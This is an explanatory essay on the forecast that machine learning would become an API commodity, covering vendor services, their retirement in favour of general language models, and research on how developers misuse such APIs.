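# Will machine learning become a commodity that any developer can call through an API?

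## The forecast and the claims inside it

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. In the 2010s a number of technology companies and analysts forecast that its most common abilities, such as translating text, transcribing speech and recognising what a picture shows, would become ready-made services. An ordinary developer would be able to add one to a program, much as developers already rented storage space, without hiring a specialist or collecting training data. Forecasters often said that machine learning would become a commodity, which also implies claims about competition between suppliers, prices and who ends up with the profit. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all selling such services by 2017. People have since made the same forecast about large language models, which translate, classify, summarise and write code on request, and suppliers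 have begun to retire some of the older services in favour of these models.

### Models, APIs and commodities

A trained model is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. A program sets these values using examples, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans explained in *Does AI make strong tech companies stronger?* (2018). A programmer writing rules to recognise cats would have to describe edges, fur, legs and pointed ears, and the rules would fail in practice because nobody can spell out all the steps people use to recognise a cat. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects 100,000 pictures labelled "cat" and 100,000 labelled "no cat", and a statistical program finds what separates them. In most modern systems, training means running the model on an example,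 measuring the error, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeating this many times. The models Evans described each did one job. A translation model could not recognise cats, and General Electric's gas turbine data could not help detect credit-card fraud.

Training is the laborious part of machine learning. When Amazon (2017) launched a set of machine-learning products, it listed the steps involved: cleaning and transforming the data, choosing an algorithm, tuning what could be millions of parameters, managing clusters of servers, and repeating the process as the model went out of date. Amazon had reason to make this work sound hard because it was selling products to reduce it, but the list is fair. Running the finished model on a new input, called inference, takes far less effort per answer. Most of the forecast depends on this difference. If one company pays to train a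 model once, it can use that model to answer requests from thousands of customers, who don't have to train anything.

The customers reach the model through an application programming interface, or API. Fortune (2016), reporting on Google's early language and speech services, described APIs as the parts of software that let different programs communicate and share information. The developer's program sends a request over the internet, and the supplier's computers run the model and return an answer, usually for a fee per use. Amazon's image service, Rekognition, is typical. The program sends a photograph and receives labels for the objects and scenes in it, each with a confidence score. The developer never has a copy of the model and doesn't need to know how it works.

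A product that is easy to buy is a commodity in the economist's sense only if buyers treat its suppliers as interchangeable and so choose mainly on price. Suppose two companies each spend $1 to translate a long document and charge $3. If buyers see no difference between the translations, a company that drops its price to $2.90 takes the other's customers. The other responds with $2.80, and the cutting stops only near $1, where a further cut would lose money on every sale. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur, lists the conditions that produce it: the products are alike, the sellers have similar costs, each can serve the whole market, they can change prices freely without colluding, and buyers can switch easily. The $1 covers the cost of one more translation but none of the cost of training the model, so a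 price war in this market could be very damaging to the companies that do the training.

### How people stated the forecast

In March 2016 Google offered customers both a platform for training models on their own data and a set of pre-trained models for translation, images and speech, which would help their applications "see, hear and translate". By Google's Cloud Next conference in 2017, the range covered vision, video, speech, natural language, translation and job search, according to InfoQ's *Google Announces Cloud Machine Learning API Updates* (2017).

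Soon afterwards, a reader sent Rachel Thomas a statement about Google Cloud and asked whether it was true. Thomas wrote a data science advice column and taught a free online deep learning course for programmers. According to the statement, Google had figured out language and speech, and anyone could now use the results through an API: "The secret sauce has been commoditized." Entrepreneurs would build their own secret sauce on top, in less and less time.

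Amazon had already promised this in 2016, when its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, published *Bringing the Magic of Amazon AI and Alexa to Apps on AWS* on his blog, All Things Distributed. He wrote that very few developers had managed to build applications with AI capabilities, because the work took people with doctorates and access to vast amounts of data. Three new services, for chatbots, synthetic speech and image analysis, would remove that work, and any developer could use them through an API call. A year later Amazon added transcription, translation, text analysis and video recognition, explicitly for developers who were not machine-learning experts. The translation service began with English and six other languages. These are sales texts, but they are useful because they state exactly what Amazon was offering, which was machine learning that developers could use without expertise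 or data of their own.

Evans gave a fuller version, with an account of the market, in his 2019 essay *The deployment phase of machine learning*. He wrote that the early companies in the field had each built a platform for a narrow ability such as image recognition, voice recognition or sentiment analysis. Some had thrived, but he thought the big cloud platforms (Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure) had absorbed most of that business and now sold recognition alongside storage, databases and computing power. Newer companies were using those abilities to solve one specific problem for one kind of customer, and Evans compared this process to the spread of relational databases. His best example was Descript, an audio editor that could be built on the voice recognition available from cloud platforms, just as start-ups that rent storage no longer spend millions of dollars on storage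 arrays. Evans doubted that anyone should start a general voice-recognition platform to compete with AWS, but he was equally sure that AWS would never build Descript.

Hare and LaForme (2018) reviewed Descript for the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, soon after the software's launch. Descript transcribed a recording with Google's speech service. The user then edited the transcript like any other text, and Descript made the matching cuts in the audio. This kind of editing requires the time at which each word occurs in the recording, which transcription services such as Amazon's could return. LaForme uploaded a 45-minute podcast and had the transcript in less than a minute. Descript charged 15 cents per minute of audio, or 7 cents to customers who also paid $10 a month.

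By 2019 Descript had dropped its metered charge. It offered up to three hours of voice content free, then charged $10 a month with transcription included. This fits the forecast fairly well, since transcription had become a bought-in ingredient and customers were paying for the editor. But even Descript, the forecast's ideal customer, combined this rented ability with one of its own. In the same announcement, it said it had joined forces with Lyrebird, a start-up founded by three doctoral students in Montreal, whose software could build a synthetic copy of a person's voice from a few minutes of recording. Deleting words had needed only speech recognition, but adding new ones in the speaker's voice needed a model that Descript wanted to own.

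In 2026 the argument is about general models. In the slide presentation *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) concluded that models "do seem to be commodities" so far and expected innovation to move to the products built on them. He quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water" that people buy on a meter. Altman presumably meant this as an ambition. Evans compared it with mobile networks, a trillion-dollar industry on which other companies built all the valuable uses.

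### The objection of 2017

Thomas told her reader that the statement was false. She argued that the existing services were either too narrow to be widely useful or tried to be general and performed unacceptably badly. She also thought programmers would do better to learn deep learning than to buy a service, because about 70 hours of study would make someone who could already code an effective practitioner.

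For the business side of the argument she turned to Bradford Cross, a company founder and venture investor who had published *Five AI Startup Predictions for 2017* that March. The Japanese site Academication-AI (2017) reprinted long extracts. Cross predicted that machine learning as a service would fail again because it had no customers. He argued that competent buyers needed machine-learning staff to build models that worked in production, and those staff would use the same free, open-source tools that the services ran on. Incompetent buyers would not get machine learning to work even with an API, so they would buy finished applications that solved a larger problem for them. Cross added that the idea had been failing for nearly ten years. IBM, Intel and Salesforce had bought its best-known start-ups for their staff, and he had not yet seen a company of any size using the big suppliers' APIs.

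Others in the industry had raised similar doubts. In *Black Box Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2015), the programmer Erik Bernhardsson thought that fitting a model was easy compared with turning a messy business question into something a model could answer. A company could train a model to predict which customers would leave, for example, and still learn nothing about what to do. He also expected that within a year open-source libraries would offer pre-trained image models as good as any API. In O'Reilly's *Challenges facing predictive APIs*, a co-founder of one of the first companies in the field conceded that skilled data scientists would see little in these APIs that they could not get for free.

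But that essay also identified a customer whom Cross left out, the application developer. According to the essay, application developers probably just want to add a capability to their product, and need a service that does not force them to become second-rate data scientists. They are competent at software but don't know machine learning, so they belong to neither of Cross's groups. Descript's use of Google's speech service fits this description closely.

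The objection is also much stronger against one of Google's two products than against the other. Customers who train a model on their own records have to frame the question, prepare the data and judge the result, and a developer with no training in the subject may well fail at each step. A developer who wants a French paragraph translated into English has nothing to frame, since the task is already defined and is the same for every buyer. Later usage also undercuts Cross's remark about never seeing the APIs in use, at least for speech. Barnes (2022), in *From insights to robots, Speech AI use cases have exploded*, reports that by April 2022 Google's speech service was processing more than a billion minutes of speech a month. That shows the service had a market, but Barnes was the product's manager and his figure counts minutes, not customers, so a few large and expert buyers could account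 for much of it.

Cross accepted much of the forecast. He wrote that "low level task-based AI gets commoditized quickly", and so advised founders to build complete products for a single industry. He and Evans nearly agreed on where the money would go, but they disagreed about whether an ordinary developer could do anything useful with the services.

### Six claims

The forecast contains at least six claims, so a person can believe one and reject another. The evidence on each claim is of a different kind.

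| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | A supplier can put the ability behind an API and serve many different buyers with the same model | Most buyers turn out to need a model of their own |
| No expertise | A developer who knows no machine learning can build sound software on the service | Software built this way often misuses the model or its answers |
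| No data | Buyers get adequate results without supplying examples | Results become good enough only after buyers supply their own |
| Interchangeable suppliers | A buyer can change supplier cheaply and notice little difference | Rewriting, retesting or contract terms hold buyers in place |
| Price near cost | Competition pushes the price down towards the cost of inference | Suppliers keep wide margins for years |
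| Profit elsewhere | Most of the profit goes to companies other than the model's supplier | The suppliers keep a large share for themselves |

Although the 2017 statement about the secret sauce talked of commodities, it covered little more than packaging and the idea that no expertise is needed. Evans's account also covers where new companies and their products arise.

The claims support one another less than one might expect. An application that needs no data of its own still requires judgement. In Evans's 2018 essay, software for lawyers can search a million emails for anxious ones without any training on the case at hand, because examples of anxiety can come from anywhere. But somebody has to decide how confident the software must be before a lawyer relies on it, and developers who use Rekognition must make the same decision about the confidence scores attached to its labels. A falling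 price does not show that competition has reduced the supplier's margin, since the price may be falling only because the supplier's costs are. A supplier may also accept earning nothing on recognition if it draws customers to its storage and computing.

Cloud computing, which absorbed the recognition services, shows that a service can be easy to use through an API without becoming a commodity. A start-up can rent storage and processing without employing anyone who knows how to run a data centre, yet cloud suppliers still charge more than cost. Narayanan and Kapur examined six capital-intensive industries and found that only cloud computing and chip manufacturing escaped the thin margins of railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines. In chip manufacturing, one company, TSMC, came close to a monopoly at the leading edge. Cloud suppliers made it expensive for customers to switch, with managed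 services that are hard to leave, fees for moving data out, and agreements that commit customers to a level of spending.

Evans observed in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026) that nobody using Snap cares which company's cloud it runs on, but developers have good reasons for choosing one cloud over another, and the three big suppliers have very different market shares as a result. He added that running a cloud gives a company no control over the products that others build on it. The evidence for the profit claim is therefore also mixed, because the suppliers kept healthy margins on the infrastructure while the makers of the applications kept control of their products.

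## From one service per task to one general model

Vendors have offered machine learning through APIs in three forms: services that train a model on the customer's own examples, pretrained services that each do a single task, and general models that do whatever task the customer describes in writing. One general model can serve a wider range of buyers than forecasters in the 2010s expected, and the large cloud companies have begun to close older services and direct many of their customers to general models.

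### Three ways to package an ability

Microsoft's Custom Vision trains a model on the customer's own pictures. For example, a parts supplier uploads and labels photographs with and without a particular bracket. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* recommends starting with about 50 images per label. The service fits a model to them and reports its accuracy. The supplier's software can then send a new photograph and get back a label, or a label plus the object's coordinates in the picture. The customer supplies the data and pays for the training, and nobody else uses the model.

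Microsoft warns that Custom Vision is a poor choice for detecting subtle differences such as minor cracks or dents, which is a serious limit for factory quality control. Microsoft also describes the model as measuring its accuracy by testing itself on the images it trained on. If that is literally how it works, the score will be higher than the model's accuracy on new pictures.

Vendors have sold the same kind of service for data in tables. A phone company could upload one row per past customer, with a column recording who left, and get a model that scores current customers on how likely they are to leave.

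Microsoft's sentiment analysis service performs a single task. Microsoft has already gathered the examples and paid for the training, and it recovers the cost through fees. The customer's program sends text, and the service labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral, with confidence scores that add up to 1. It then labels the whole document, using "mixed" if there is at least one positive and one negative sentence. In Microsoft's example, a hotel guest thought the room was great but the staff unfriendly. Basic sentiment analysis might report only that the comment is negative, while an optional setting returns the two opinions separately. Customers cannot change the model, so a hotel that wanted to sort complaints into noise, cleanliness and price would need a different tool.

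If the hotel uses a general model, it can write that request in plain language. Its program sends these instructions, called a prompt, with the guest's comment, and the model returns text in the format the prompt specifies. The vendor has again supplied the training data and paid for the training. The customer usually pays per token, a short piece of text, for both input and output. If the answers are poor, the customer can add a few worked examples to the prompt, or pay to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. Most of the customer's effort goes into describing the task, whereas Custom Vision needed labelled pictures.

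### What the vendors are closing

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all closed older services or set dates for doing so. The main cases, from the companies' own documentation, are these:

| Service | What changes | Where the vendor sends customers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend: topic modelling, event detection, prompt safety | Closed to new customers on 30 April 2026 | General models for topics and events, a dedicated filter for prompt safety |
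| Amazon Rekognition: streaming video, bulk image analysis | Closed to new customers on 30 April 2026 | Rekognition's own image API |
| Amazon Fraud Detector | Closed to new customers on 7 November 2025 | Mainly tools that train on the customer's records |
| Microsoft Custom Vision | Support ends on 25 September 2028 | Automated training tools or general models |
| Microsoft Image Analysis | Stops on 25 September 2028 | Dedicated services for text and faces, general models for much of the rest |
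| Microsoft entity linking | Stops on 1 September 2028 | Another single-task language feature |
| Microsoft sentiment analysis | Stops on 31 March 2029 | No replacement in the notice |
| Google AutoML Text | Stopped on 15 June 2025 | Gemini, Google's general model |

These changes affect existing customers very differently. According to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, accounts that used the Comprehend features in the previous 12 months keep their access, and Amazon has given no end date. Microsoft, by contrast, warns that calls to Image Analysis will fail after the service's deadline. The 2029 date for sentiment analysis comes from the documentation Microsoft publishes for Azure in China. The same documentation lists key phrase extraction, question answering and summarisation as "legacy capabilities", so Microsoft may well retire them next.

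LUIS was a Microsoft service that worked out what a user wanted from a sentence. Microsoft shut it down on 31 March 2026 and directed customers to a successor called conversational language understanding. Customers can still train the successor on their own examples, but in 2025 Microsoft added an option that uses a large language model and needs no extra training.

Google gave the fullest reasons for such a move. Customers had used AutoML Text to train their own models to classify documents, extract names or judge sentiment. Google Cloud told them that Gemini understood language better and would generally cost less. But it warned that extracting names and other details might cost more, because a general model has to write out the complete structured answer. It also warned that the new software libraries were incompatible with the old ones, so customers had to plan a migration.

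The closures are weak evidence that general models do the work better, since a vendor may also drop a product that few people buy. Microsoft withdrew a trial version of custom sentiment analysis in January 2025, explaining that it judged features by customer demand and feedback and would prioritize custom features built on generative AI. Amazon has also shut down services that a general model could not obviously replace. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists Lookout for Metrics and Lookout for Vision, both of which ended in October 2025.

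Translation and recognition, the abilities that the original forecast named, have mostly survived as separate services. In late 2026, *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services with an end date, included no translation, speech or image-recognition service. The rest of Rekognition remains open to new customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, as does the rest of Comprehend. Google Cloud's image service, the Vision API, has lost only celebrity recognition and a version of text reading that ran on customers' own machines. Microsoft still sells services for reading text in documents and recognising faces, and in June 2026 it released a better version of its tool for detecting personal data such as names and phone numbers.

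Some of the remaining single-task services now use language models. Since February 2026, customers have been able to fine-tune the language model in Google's translation service, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes*. Microsoft's summarisation feature has used a fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, since February 2025. A developer who calls these services sends text and gets back a translation or a summary, much as before. A service sold for a single task may therefore run on a general model that the vendor has adapted.

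Vendors also sell single-task services to developers who already use a general model. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) offered its language features as tools for AI agents, programs in which a general model chooses the steps. It promised developers more control and consistency. For example, an agent can call the personal-data service to remove names from a transcript before processing it further.

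### Moving event detection to a general model

Amazon's Comprehend service analyses text. Its event detection feature finds financial events, such as takeovers and bankruptcies, and identifies the people and companies involved. Amazon has published both the original request and a replacement that uses a general model, so readers can compare the two closely.

In the original version, the developer puts documents in Amazon's online storage. The program then sends a request giving the documents' location, a place for the results, the language, and the event types wanted, from a list of 11. The service returns a job number and later writes a results file. The sample in AWS's *Async analysis for event detection* is about Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods. Its results file lists three entities: "Amazon", "Whole Foods" and "over a year ago". It also records an acquisition, with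 Amazon as the investor, Whole Foods as the company bought, and "acquire" as the trigger, the word that signals the event. Each item has a confidence score and its position in the text, counted in characters.

AWS's replacement uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, though customers can choose another. The developer's program sends the model one document and a prompt of several hundred words, which specifies the events to look for, the words that signal each event, the kinds of entity, the roles entities can play and the layout of the answer. The program gets the answer directly, without waiting for a job to finish. The layout closely follows the old one, presumably so the developer's other software can still read the answers.

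The answers would differ in several ways, as a comparison of the prompt with AWS's *Events*, the reference page for the old service, makes clear:

| | Comprehend event detection | AWS's suggested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Event types | 11 | 8 |
| Entity types | 9 | 7 |
| Roles in a rights issue (an offer of new shares to existing shareholders) | 12 | 3 |
| Signal for an event | A word or phrase that the trained model picks out | A single word from a fixed list |
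| Confidence scores | 0.916 for the date in the sample, above 0.99 for the companies | Mostly confined to between 0.95 and 0.999 |

Some of these differences would lose information without any error message. Comprehend's definition of an employment event includes firing, but the prompt's list of employment words has "hired", "resigned" and "retired" but no word for dismissal. The prompt also limits the model to entities in the same sentence as the trigger. In the Whole Foods sample, "Amazon" begins at character 33 and "acquire" at character 373, so they are probably in different sentences. If so, a model that followed the rule strictly would report an acquisition with no buyer.

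The confidence scores cause a different problem. Suppose a bank has staff check every item that scores below 0.93. Under the old service, they would have checked the date in the sample. Under the new prompt, they would check nothing in that category, because AWS has told the model to write a score of at least 0.95. The software would still run, but the check would no longer work. This is one way developers can misuse a model's answers without noticing.

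Comprehend also made mistakes. Its sample answer includes a merger, triggered by the word "combined", with Whole Foods as the only participant, although AWS defines a merger as two or more companies uniting. A customer could do little about that except report it. With the prompt, the customer can add "fired" to the list, remove the same-sentence rule or include a new event type such as a product recall. AWS advises customers to make such changes in small steps and test each one. The general model is more flexible, but the customer has to do work that Amazon's specialists used to do.

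AWS's replacement for topic modelling changes the task. Topic modelling usually means finding themes that nobody has named in advance in a large set of documents. Under AWS's new instructions, the customer must define the topics first, and the sample prompt lists ten, including earnings, dividends and bankruptcy. That suits a company that already knows its categories, but one that wanted to discover them would have to write a different prompt and check whether the themes were consistent across thousands of documents.

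### General models against dedicated systems

The main public test of machine translation (MT) is the annual shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which research groups and companies translate the same texts and the organisers compare the results. The organisers subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" (LLM stands for large language model). The 2025 subtitle was "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets", presumably because easy texts no longer separated the good systems from one another. For 2026 the organisers had people judge the translations on a large scale.

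*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Amsterdam group used language models for all 23 translation directions. For each passage, a model writes a translation and repeatedly refines it, producing a pool of candidates. Language models then compare every pair of candidates, and the candidate with the most votes becomes the entry. On the 2025 test set, this method was clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and choosing the highest scorer. Both methods choose among a language model's own candidates, so the comparison does not measure the gap between a general model and a dedicated translation system.

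The procedure is also expensive. With eight candidates, for example, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements on top of the eight translations, whereas an ordinary request produces a single translation. A developer who sends a paragraph to a general model once should not expect the quality of a competition entry. Copying the whole procedure means paying for dozens of requests and waiting longer for the answer.

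Companies are still building specialised translators, but they now tend to start from language models. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes an entry trained specifically for translation, partly by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The AI company Cohere presented *North Small Translate* (2026) as a cost-effective translation model. Both are evidence that developers still see a gain from specialising.

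For images, Microsoft's advice to customers leaving Image Analysis is a useful guide, although it is a vendor's recommendation and includes no accuracy figures. Microsoft has an incentive to promote general models, which it sells through its Foundry platform, but it still recommends dedicated services for reading text in images (Document Intelligence) and for working with faces (Face). For searching or sorting large numbers of images, it suggests models such as Google's SigLIP, which can match pictures to written labels without further training. It suggests general models to customers who want to build something of their own from the remaining features. Microsoft also tells all of these customers to test the replacement before using it.

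Speech recognition has changed the least among the services the big vendors sell, perhaps partly because of the kind of output customers need. Descript's editor, for example, relies on the time of every word, much like the character positions in the Comprehend example. A dedicated service includes these times in its normal output, while a general model that writes them as text has to get each number right. A small error would hardly matter in a meeting summary, but it would make Descript cut the recording in the wrong place.

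### Evans's washing machines

In *Ways to think about machine learning* (2018), Evans argued against the idea that machine learning was a single, general-purpose thing that Google or Microsoft had built and everyone else would rent. He wrote that people in the 1950s imagined humanoid robots walking around the kitchen, but they got washing machines. A washing machine automates only one job, and Evans expected each use of machine learning to be similarly specialized, with its own data, implementation and way of reaching customers. In many cases, he also expected a separate company to build it.

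General models have made much of Evans's claim out of date for tasks that involve ordinary language. Event detection and topic modelling were separate features of Comprehend, and AWS now recommends the same family of models for both. A customer can switch between the two tasks by changing the prompt, without collecting new training data. Much of what Evans called the implementation is now a prompt of a page or two. The prompt still differs for every problem, as the gaps in AWS's event prompt show, but a developer can write a first version in an afternoon.

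So far, Evans has been right about company records and measurements. Fraud is a good test, because the evidence lies in a particular company's transactions. AWS has closed its fraud service to new customers, and its *Amazon Fraud Detector availability change* recommends that they use AutoGluon, an open-source tool that automates model training. It does not suggest a language model. Microsoft's *AI Services Anomaly Detector will be retired on 1 October 2026* (2023) gave customers three years' notice that the company would close its service for finding unusual values in a series of measurements, and named no replacement.

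One of Evans's examples falls between these cases. A company that supplied seats to carmakers had put a small neural network on a cheap chip with a smartphone camera sensor to detect wrinkles in the fabric. A general model might now recognise a wrinkle from a written description, but the factory would have to send every picture to a data centre and pay for each answer. The chip checks the fabric on the spot for almost nothing. The single-purpose model may therefore remain in use here because it is faster and cheaper, even if a general model can match its accuracy.

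The part of Evans's claim about different companies depends on more than the model. He described a team at a large American media company that knew machine learning could index ten years of video interviews with athletes, and asked him what they should look for. A general model makes the indexing much easier to set up, but someone who knows the business still has to decide what to look for.

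## What a developer still has to know

Under the forecast, a developer who knew no machine learning would be able to build sound software on these services. Several research groups have tested this by reading the code of applications that call such services, first the single-task services of 2020 and later general models. They found faults in most of the applications, although many of them have little to do with machine learning.

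### Calling a function that nobody can specify

Suppose a function adds sales tax to a price. Its author can state the rule in a sentence, so a developer knows what the function should return and can check it on a few prices. If a program passes the function a word instead of a number, it stops with an error message.

*Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains why a learned function is harder to call correctly. Such a function imitates human judgement, and nobody can write down exactly what it should return for every photograph. Its task may also overlap with another function's. To find a book in a picture, a developer could reasonably call either a service that labels the whole image or one that labels each object. The developer also has to choose a threshold for acting on the answer, as with Rekognition's confidence scores. The training examples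 matter too. In the paper's test of 100 photographs at several sizes, Google's image service took longer to answer as the images grew, but its accuracy stopped improving at 640 by 480 pixels, probably because the model had learned from small pictures.

Wrong answers are also hard to notice. If the service mistakes a cat for a fox, it returns "fox" in the usual format, and the program keeps running. Wan and colleagues used the term "accuracy bugs" for faults in the calling code that make the answers worse than they need to be. They warned that developers may blame the model for these bugs, even when a small change to their own code would fix them.

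### 360 applications from 2020

The researchers checked about 1,200 randomly chosen projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, that used Google's or Amazon's services. They kept 360 that tackled a real problem and did more than print the service's answer, split evenly among vision, speech and language services. They studied each project as it stood on 1 August 2020.

Developers had rarely reported misuses of these services, so the researchers had to find them themselves. They read the manuals, measured the services' speed and accuracy, and examined every call in the 360 projects. When a call looked wrong, they ran the software and compared that call with a better way of calling the service. They counted a misuse only if it could crash the software, made its results worse, slowed it down or cost more money. About 69% of the projects had at least one misuse, and 133 had more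 than one kind.

The table gives the main kinds, with each count out of the applications that used the relevant service:

| Misuse | Applications affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither checking the input nor handling errors | 206 of 360 | Crashes |
| Sending larger images than the model can use | 106 of 120 | Slower |
| Misreading a sentiment score | 24 of 62 | Wrong results |
| Making several calls where one combined call would do | 18 of 20 | Slower |
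| Paying for synthetic speech of a sentence that never changes | 15 of 60 | Slower, more expensive |
| Calling the wrong one of two similar services | 15, across three pairs of services | Less accurate |
| Waiting idly for a slow service meant for long recordings | 7 of 9 | Slower |

One of the 360 applications, Whats-In-Your-Fridge, sends a photograph of the inside of a fridge to a vision service and suggests recipes. Its developers called image classification, which gives one label for the whole picture, but the app needed object detection, which gives a label for each object. If the fridge held eggs, spinach and half a lemon, the app might receive only "food", which is not enough to suggest a recipe. Both services accept the same photograph and return labels, so the program runs without an error. Phoenix, an application for spotting fires in photographs, had the same fault. It would probably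 miss a small flame in a large scene, and its developers confirmed the bug.

JournalBot is an app that reads a user's journal and shows an encouraging message if the writing sounds unhappy. Its developers misunderstood the output of Google's sentiment service, which returns a score from −1 to 1 for how negative or positive the text is, and a magnitude from zero upwards for how strong the emotion is. Google told developers in its manual to use both, and to treat a text as neutral if either was close to zero, for instance if the score was between −0.15 and 0.15. JournalBot checked only whether the score was below zero, so a dull entry about the commute that scored −0.05 would bring up a message suggesting that the user was having a bad time.

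The researchers wrote a program to look for this mistake in a larger set of 975 Python applications and found it in 360 of them (37%). Microsoft's sentiment service returns "neutral" as one of its labels, which makes the mistake much harder to commit, so the problem comes partly from how the supplier designs the output.

The 69% figure exaggerates how much machine learning a developer needs to know. The largest group, 206 applications, would crash if the service rejected their input. Amazon's face comparison, for example, accepted only images smaller than 5 megabytes, so an automatic door that relied on it could stop working if someone fitted a better camera. Failing to handle rejected input is careless programming and would cause trouble with any web service. Misunderstanding what the model does accounts for at most 39 applications, about 11% of the total (24 that misread sentiment and 15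 that called the wrong service). None of the accuracy-lowering faults the researchers listed involved translation or speech recognition, which return ordinary text.

Speech recognition did lead to expensive mistakes. Google billed for it in 15-second units, rounded up. An application called Audio-Sentence-Split cut recordings into clips of one or two seconds and sent each clip separately, so a minute of audio could cost around 50 cents instead of around 3. Its developer could have sent the whole recording and cut it afterwards, using the times the service returns for every word. Wan and colleagues wrote wrappers, small programs that sit between an application and a service, to shrink large images, check inputs and choose the faster type of call. A supplier could build the same help into the service, so some of what developers needed to know in 2020 was avoidable.

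Specialists also misuse machine-learning services. Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025) surveyed 50 practitioners for *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, and about two-thirds were machine-learning engineers or data scientists. Among respondents who agreed that misreading a service's output was a misuse, 82% had seen it in at least some of their projects. Among those who agreed that calling the wrong service was a misuse, 74% had seen it. Respondents most often blamed a poor understanding of what the services could do (58%) and a lack of documentation (50%). Most still found the services worthwhile, and 82% said the services had saved development time.

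The same researchers found 290 misuses of 20 kinds in 87 GitHub projects. That catalogue is much broader than the 2020 one because it includes mistakes in training and running one's own model, such as failing to save progress during a long training job. A developer who only sends text to a translation service would never encounter most of the 20 kinds.

### Which faults general models remove and which they add

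A general model would remove most of the difficulty behind the fridge app's mistake. The developer would send the photograph and ask for every food in it, without choosing between similar services. JournalBot's developers could ask for one of three words instead of interpreting two numbers. The model might still overlook the lemon, or report one that isn't there, and the program would again carry on as normal.

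Software that calls a language model can still have integration defects, which are faults in how the software calls the model or uses its answer, rather than faults in the model. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for these defects in 100 open-source applications as they stood in May 2024. Each application combined a language model with a store of documents, which it searched for relevant passages to add to the prompt. The researchers went through more than 3,000 problem reports from the projects' users and developers, then searched all 100 applications for the same patterns. They found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77% of the applications had more than three types.

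That looks worse than the 69% of 2020, but the samples are too different to compare directly. Shao and colleagues left out simple programs that only pass text to a model, and an application with a document store has more parts that can fail. Their counts are more useful for showing which faults persisted and which were new:

| What the developer has to get right | Single-task services, 2020 | General models, 2024 |
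|---|---|---|
| Choosing the service | 15 applications called the wrong one | One model does many tasks |
| Checking the input | 206 of 360 did not | 83 of 100 did not |
| Using the answer | 24 of 62 misread sentiment scores | 26 of 100 received answers in an unsuitable format |
| Describing the task | The supplier had already defined it | 77 of 100 gave the model unclear context |
| Keeping within the length limit | Part of checking the input | 85 of 100 could send too much text |
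| Keeping track of a conversation | Rarely needed | 44 of 100 did it poorly |

The document-processing application h2oGPT needed its model to answer in JSON, a strict text format for data. The model sometimes used a different notation, and the program failed when it tried to read the answer. Other answers were in correct JSON but lacked a dollar sign or gave the time in the wrong form. Robby-chatbot, which answers questions about documents, put a document's entire text into the prompt. *Le Petit Prince*, at over 15,000 words, was too long for the model, which would have received only part of it. Fifty volunteers who rated a selection of the chatbot's answers were dissatisfied with about 63% of them.

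Suppliers have since made some of these faults avoidable. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a setting that makes the API return answers in a layout the developer specifies. This setting would have prevented h2oGPT's notation errors, but it doesn't check whether a price is correct. Newer models also accept far longer inputs, but the developer pays for every token.

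Many developers do not use these settings. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues searched 692 open-source systems for nine risky habits and found at least one in 73.5% of them. In the files checked by hand, the most common habit was requesting a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4o", instead of a dated version. The supplier can then change the model's behaviour while the application's code stays the same. Some of the other habits matter less, such as leaving "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, at its default. Some newer models no longer have that setting. The search program examined one file at a time, so it could wrongly flag a project that kept its settings in another file.

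### Writing prompts

Developers often describe the task poorly. The bug types in *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of software built around language models, include prompts with missing context, missing specifications and unclear instructions.

ChatIQ, a chatbot that Shao and colleagues tested, had stored an email inviting people to discuss a work plan. When a user asked about the meeting, it said the agenda would include an annual gathering and training for new employees, neither of which was in the email. The researchers suggested telling the model to answer precisely from the given file. Another application, RealChar, plays fictional characters, but when a user asked whether it was an AI, it said it was a language model. A developer can forbid that in one sentence, but has to think of the question first. End users reported 320 of the 546 defects in the study, which suggests that the developers'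 own testing missed many of them.

Writing a good prompt depends partly on knowing the subject. Someone who had worked in a personnel department could have noticed that Amazon's event prompt lacked "fired". It also depends on knowing how models tend to behave, such as writing more than the program needs or losing track of details from earlier in a long conversation. None of this requires knowing how to train a model. The 70 hours of study that Thomas recommended to programmers in 2017 would probably help less than a few days spent trying awkward inputs and reading the answers.

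Faults in prompts can also be hard to trace. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 146 integration defects from real software. In one, the application evo.ninja started a web search when users asked "what can you do?" The cause was that nobody had written a prompt for questions about the application itself, although the code that assigned questions to its agents looked responsible. A programmer looking only for faulty code could easily have missed this.

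### Public code and commercial software

The fault counts in these studies come from public code, and companies rarely publish the software they sell. Faults of this kind may be rarer in commercial software, because a company with paying customers has more reason to test, monitor and repair its product than a student with a weekend project. Wan and colleagues could not tell how many people used the 360 applications they studied, and some may have had hardly any users.

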